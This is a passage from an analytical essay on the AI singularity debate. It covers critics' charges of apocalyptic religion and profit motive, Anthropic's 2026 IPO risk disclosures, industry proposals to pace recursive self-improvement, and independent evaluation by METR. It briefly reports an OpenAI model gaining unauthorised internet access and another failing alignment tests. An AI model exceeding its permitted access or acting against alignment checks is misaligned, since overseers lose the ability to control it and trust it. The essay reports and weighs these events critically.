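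The post fitted what Torres had told Jacobin (2025) about Musk and other technology leaders a year earlier. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) uses the post to attack a wider group that includes Scott Alexander. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander had said that scientists should get the time they need to solve alignment, but warned that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres considers this "pro-extinctionist". Torres also criticises *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by Kokotajlo in which people willingly hand over power to virtuous AIs.

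Torres argues that advocates of such a handover have not thought about how it would happen. Torres estimates that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive do not want AI to take over, so an attempt could lead to war. Torres presents this as a prediction and supports only debate and persuasion.

The count is rhetorical, but the objection is serious. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, nobody would have asked most of the world whether it wanted to be governed by machines. But "extinction" is the wrong word for what Alexander describes. People who live on in comfort under AI rule are still alive but have lost power. One reader whom Torres quotes more accurately calls this "human disempowerment". The essay is also about what people want. Musk may hope for a successor to humanity, but that is not evidence about whether AI can improve itself quickly.

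### The comparison with religion

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known version of this comparison in a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI". He found in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec a "fantastic paradise" much like the one promised in Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, quotes Geraci and compares the two stories stage by stage:

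| Stage | Religious prophecy | AI story |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed world | sin and suffering | ageing bodies and limited minds |
| Prophecy | a warning that the end is coming | a forecast of superintelligence |
| Trials | war, famine and deception | lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Crisis | good confronts evil | AI escapes human control |
| Rescue | God or a messiah intervenes | a few researchers solve alignment |
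| Paradise | a new heaven and a new earth | abundance and life without a body |

Thelot also sees an elect in both stories, with those who can afford to upload their minds or leave the planet taking the place of the faithful who enter the kingdom. Kurzweil fits the comparison especially well. He replied "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and he calls the singularity our "destiny".

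But Thelot's own secular example of the rescue stage is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would follow the same stages. The pattern fits true warnings as well as false ones, so it can't support Thelot's conclusion that policymakers need not pay these warnings much attention. Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Those failures are a reason to start out sceptical, though the list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it.

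Other features don't match. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, while Christians who await the Last Judgment don't try to prevent it. MIRI's leaders think that humanity will probably lose, but in the religious story good is certain to win. AI forecasters also publish predictions that other people can check, such as METR's doubling times and the milestones in *AI 2027*, and they revise their dates.

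A forecast is scientific if evidence could have moved its date in either direction. Changing the date is not enough, since followers of the American preacher William Miller also recalculated the date of Christ's return in 1844, after the first one had passed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast passes this test because it has moved in both directions, most recently in response to METR's findings at Anthropic. Hassabis's "foothills of the singularity" fails it because no observation could count against it. The religious comparison is therefore fair to only some of the claims in this debate.

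Farrell traces both optimists and pessimists to Vinge. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, he describes a schism between two faiths. Rationalists assume that a superhuman mind would pursue goals people can understand, so they try to predict and constrain it with game theory, much as Renaissance magicians tried to bind demons. *Effective accelerationists*, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, are inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomed the prospect that markets and machines would overwhelm human understanding. Farrell regards Andreessen's techno-optimism as a milder version of Land's vision.

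DAIR quotes Torres's view that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. This is compatible with a schism, since the two groups can share a vision and disagree about whether anyone can steer towards it. Farrell himself bets that both are wrong, and that AI will be neither a mind with a will of its own nor a force of chaos. The history of the metaphors can't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about machines.

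### Why the same data move people differently

The forecaster Theodore Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, but he thought the data showed the middle of a single S-shaped curve that would soon flatten. Kurzweil interpreted the same data as a series of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that add up to endless exponential growth.

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", and argue that the two camps disagree less about AI systems than about how technology changes over history. Each camp has to answer three questions, usually implicitly: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether new ideas will outpace the obstacles to progress, keep up with them or fall behind.

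A calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose that another year of rapid progress has a 90 percent chance if growth will continue for decades, and a 60 percent chance if it is about to level off. One person begins 80 percent confident that growth will continue, and another begins at 10 percent. If both follow the rules of probability, and each year counts as separate evidence, their confidence changes like this:

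| What they observe | Began at 80 percent | Began at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One year of rapid progress | 86 percent | 14 percent |
| Four such years in a row | 95 percent | 36 percent |
| One slow year instead | 50 percent | 3 percent |

After one year of rapid progress they still disagree almost completely, though neither has made a mistake. After four years, the doubter's estimate has shifted a lot. Someone who begins at 0 or 100 percent never revises their estimate. Such certainty is close to what Fisher and Severini call the "strong" form of each position. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and strong skeptics reject long-range forecasts or give them little weight.

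Less of the dispute is philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest. A machine that only imitated understanding could still speed up AI research, so an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the answer to their first question. Their third question is close to the one economists express with *r*, which researchers can estimate, though so far badly. They also mention the worry that AI will degrade by training on its own output, but since they wrote, synthetic text has been one of the main sources of better training data. Their second question is philosophical, because no data set can show how far into the future it is safe to extend a curve.

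### What an explanation of a belief can prove

The history of these ideas should reduce the weight we give to agreement among experts. Twenty people who reach the same forecast separately provide much more evidence than twenty who got it from the same book. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls, and that only 31 percent of those asked responded. The respondents' shared background makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect test scores or computer-checked proofs.

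Critics' prior commitments can bias them too. Modis's confidence in S-curves led him to predict in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Brennan notes that Torres has called for humanity to slow or halt technological innovation, and anyone who wants that has a reason to dislike the case for AGI. Sun's interviews suggest that many people in the industry sincerely believe what they say. None of this shows who is right, because a claim can be true or false whatever people's reasons for being drawn to it.

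Beliefs about AI, unlike beliefs about an eclipse, can also affect what happens. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable will race to build it first. The forecast could then come true largely because enough powerful people acted on it, even if they first believed it for poor reasons.

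## Who gains when people believe a break is near

The people who forecast superintelligence are often the people raising money for the chips needed to build it, and some critics think this explains the forecast better than any data does. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the political version of this argument in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), where he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power".

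### Four claims that need separate evidence

O'Sullivan thinks the story helps AI companies raise money, recruit staff, win favourable rules and distract from the harm they already do. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

He argues that a company building humanity's last invention can ask investors to ignore ordinary measures of profit, and that this is why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in many of its own products, which could have been reason enough to invest.

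O'Sullivan's main example about staff is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". The staff did not side with the board, but they may simply have thought it was wrong. Belief in the danger can also lead staff to leave a company, as it did when the OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic left because of their concerns about safety.

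O'Sullivan's claim about rules is his weakest. He argues that companies posing as humanity's guardians escape democratic oversight, and he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Yet by his own account, the order put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, the same companies he accuses of this. Such an order could still benefit them if it prevented tougher rules on the products they sell now, but he does not show that anyone was about to pass such rules.

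The present harms are real. Amazon uses software to direct warehouse workers' routes and fire those who fall behind, and moderators in poor countries watch scenes of abuse so that AI can be trained to filter them out. O'Sullivan argues that governments neglect such problems because they look small next to extinction, but he doesn't test this claim, for example by counting laws, budgets or inspections. He concedes that the European Union's AI Act deals with present harms as well as future ones, so a legislature can evidently address both.

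### How a forecast directs capital

O'Sullivan's best argument explains how a prediction can help to bring about what it predicts:

1. A company forecasts superintelligence within a few years.
2. Investors who believe this, or expect other investors to, give it money.
3. The company buys chips and hires researchers who might otherwise have worked on different kinds of AI.
4. Its models improve, the forecast looks more credible, and the next round of money is easier to raise.

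As he puts it, "The future narrows to match the prediction". If the breakthroughs don't come, he expects the public to bear much of the loss, because governments will have reshaped industrial policy around the breakthroughs.

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The company therefore has to keep growing to pay for computing it has already ordered.

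Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of its shares privately, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. These companies gain from both their Anthropic shares and their sales when other investors believe the forecast.

More funding can bring a breakthrough sooner, but it can't make the next one easier to find. If *r* is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its cumulative research effort to double the efficiency of its software, however enthusiastic its investors are. Belief alone could produce a boom and some very good models, but it could not make a fading feedback loop accelerate.

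O'Sullivan also points out that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades. He thinks such a date is close enough to attract investment and distant enough to put off accountability. His explanation fits many older forecasts but not *AI 2027*, because someone trying to avoid accountability would not choose a date two years away.

### What Anthropic told its investors

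Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 is an obvious example for the critics. The company sold about $81 billion of shares, the largest initial public offering on record, while telling buyers that its research was accelerating. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how successive versions of the prospectus described the safety-policy threshold for a doubled pace of progress.

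| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement to investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in the past |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. A cynic would say that the company promised its fastest progress ever just as it was asking for money. Companies also have a strong legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because American law lets investors sue if a prospectus leaves out an important fact. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American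 market regulator, can also ask a company to expand its list. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that some changes reflect new events or the managers' own choices, and outsiders can't tell the reason for the new wording.

Where a company puts a statement is some guide to its purpose. Anthropic put the threshold among the risk factors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, which would be odd if the statement were meant to excite buyers. Other parts of the filing are plainly promotional. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the boast that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", which a duty to disclose risks does not explain.

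The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that risks took up about 80 of the 261 main pages in an earlier draft, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. It is unclear whether the warnings helped to sell shares. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), that ordinary investors "have every reason to question that path".

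Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite impression of how Anthropic treats danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down and tries to sound like a normal business. He also writes that its core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If he is right, Anthropic judged that investors would pay for self-improvement but not for talk of extinction, which is a more precise charge than the common one that AI companies profit from fear.

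Anthropic first proposed $70 to $78 a share and ended up charging $83. METR had published its assessment five days before the November 10 filing, and Anthropic had released a new model the day before the filing, so nobody can isolate the effect of one sentence about a threshold on the share price.

### A fund and a change of tone

Aschenbrenner has a more direct interest, because he started a fund to invest in AI after publishing *Situational Awareness*. Investing on a prediction usually counts in a forecaster's favour, and it is some evidence that he believes his.

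Good returns at Aschenbrenner's fund would show that other investors had come to share his view, but not that he is right about superintelligence. Suppose a fund buys shares in a power company at $100, and its manager's essay persuades other people to bid them up to $150. The fund can sell at a profit long before anyone finds out whether the essay was correct. It loses money on a false forecast only if it still holds the shares when other investors stop believing in it.

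Altman's retreat from his 2021 warning about jobs is harder to interpret. He called his fears mistaken soon before OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June 2026. That timing is strange if frightening forecasts attract money, but it makes sense if they attract taxes and angry voters. A theory about his motives could therefore account for either statement, which makes it a weak explanation of both.

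Altman softened his forecast about jobs, which was likely to make enemies, but kept the one that promised growth. In July, he announced that humanity was in the singularity. He may also have changed his mind about jobs honestly, after seeing that employment figures had barely moved.

### The dispute over pacing

Fortune (2026) pointed out that in June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares while urging an industry-wide pause. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", according to Scripps News. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported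 the call.

On November 30 Amodei published a second part with proposals for legislation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists five principles: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement and control over the pace of development. Regulators could block a model's training as well as its release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

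David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, making the same charge at greater length. Le Pogam argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off.

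Rules do burden small firms more than large ones. A legal bill of $50 million would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue but would bankrupt most start-ups. However, the proposals apply to the most advanced models, and training one already requires billions of dollars of computing, so legal fees would seldom stop a company from trying. Le Pogam's worry about unaccountable officials is more serious, because a regulator who can block training at one company can also favour another.

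The waiting period is hard to explain as regulatory capture. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, but only for models that advance the frontier. A law modeled on this rule would delay whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up, and Anthropic had one of the strongest models when Amodei proposed the waiting period.

A shared slowdown could also benefit all of the leading companies, because competitors who agree to delay better products can spend less and still charge the same. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on roughly these grounds. They claim that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei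 had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar speeches by several executives. The companies also didn't appear to slow down. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*, and Google released four Gemini models between mid-October and November 18. These releases help the companies answer the charge of collusion, but they also support the charge that the executives' speeches were empty talk.

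Self-interest may be easier to detect in the details of proposals to limit AI. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could easily game this measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Any measure will restrain some companies more than others, so a company deserves more trust if it supports a measure that hurts its own position than if it only supports pacing in general.

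### What belief has cost

Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on August 18, 2026. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did badly in alignment tests. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman signalled a delay to OpenAI's share offering as the safety risks mounted.

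With the leading companies only a few months apart, these decisions hurt OpenAI's competitive position, though a successor to the shelved model was on sale by November. They show that OpenAI feared what its existing models might do. This is the same sort of fear that leads a carmaker to recall a car with bad brakes, and it doesn't depend on a theory that AI will design better AI.

Anthropic's latest measures relate more closely to self-improvement. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Before this, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But the announcement came eleven days after trading began, when the buyers of new shares had already paid. Training runs can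 also slip for ordinary reasons, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a sacrifice or was just running late. Anthropic warns of human extinction, but in a sample week in July only about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Leaving two months before a record share offering may have been costly, depending on what Coxon had already earned. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left OpenAI soon afterwards and called its culture "broken". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but has stayed. Resigning is good evidence that someone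 holds a belief strongly, but Hubinger's example shows that people can share the belief and reach different decisions.

O'Sullivan's theory is weakest when applied to people who would gain nothing from the companies' success. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no AI company to invest in. MIRI wants governments to stop the companies from building their main product. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to leave the leading laboratories. Such people still have interests of their own, since donors who fear AI pay for much of the work on its dangers.

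### What doubters stand to gain

Huang was running Nvidia when he dismissed talk of a singularity. Nvidia sells more chips when customers think AI is powerful, and fewer when governments think it is dangerous. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Huang publicly rebuked Amodei for supporting controls on chip exports to China. Huang's position, that AGI is already here and the loop is harmless, could be correct, but it is also about the best position for selling chips.

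Investors who oppose regulation have a similar interest. Andreessen's firm backs AI start-ups, and he expects an intelligence takeoff but denies that it threatens anyone. Le Pogam runs a company that new rules might restrain. Both have a financial reason to argue against government intervention, but neither has one to doubt that AI will improve quickly.

Independent critics have far less money at stake, but they do have reputations to protect. Marcus is known for his scepticism and would lose some of his readers if he publicly changed his mind. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies and public ownership of computing power, and the case for putting these first is stronger if superintelligence is a distraction. Doubters who say only that the break isn't close also never have to admit a mistake, unlike forecasters who name 2027 and can be embarrassed in 2028. Marcus deserves credit for being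 more specific when he said that Anthropic had no "chance in hell" of reaching its projected revenue.

### When a motive is a reason for doubt

Rejecting a claim because of its source, whether a movement's origins or an executive's shares, is called the *genetic fallacy*. But motives do matter when we decide how far to trust a statement we can't check ourselves.

Suppose a company announces that AI has doubled the pace of its research, which we had thought 50 percent likely. A careful company might announce a real doubling nine times out of ten and an imaginary one only one time in ten, so its announcement should raise our confidence to 90 percent. A company desperate to impress investors might announce a real doubling just as often but an imaginary one eight times out of ten, so its announcement should raise our confidence only to 53 percent. The motive makes the announcement nearly useless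 as evidence of a doubling, but doesn't turn it into evidence against one.

A company can also have a motive to understate its progress. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the company's acceleration. That would be surprising from a company set on exaggerating, but Anthropic had a reason to be modest in that document. Zinner lists the measures its policy plans for once it meets the threshold, including records of all critical AI development, ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. A company that wants to impress shareholders and avoid extra safety work has reasons to tell shareholders and readers of its risk reports different things, so it is worth comparing its documents with each other.

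Giving independent evaluators access reduces the need to trust the company. If an evaluator would confirm the eager company's doubling claim eight times out of ten when it is true and two times out of ten when it is false, then a confirmation based on the company's data raises our confidence from 53 to 82 percent. This works only if the evaluator is willing to disagree with the company, as METR was in its published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR said that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion might still have been true, but readers without access to the private material could not have judged the argument as well.

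Evaluators have incentives as well. METR is funded by donations, but it can examine a company only with that company's permission. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, McCandlish said that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. If the law guaranteed access, as Amodei proposes, an evaluator could criticize a company harshly without worrying about being allowed back.

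Even this would leave claims about future models hard to check. Anthropic says it met its threshold partly because of what it expects from future models, but it redacted those forecasts. It doesn't say in the prospectus which models it means, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. Anthropic could publish a dated forecast of its models' test scores without revealing how it plans to achieve them, and anyone could compare the forecast with the results a year later.
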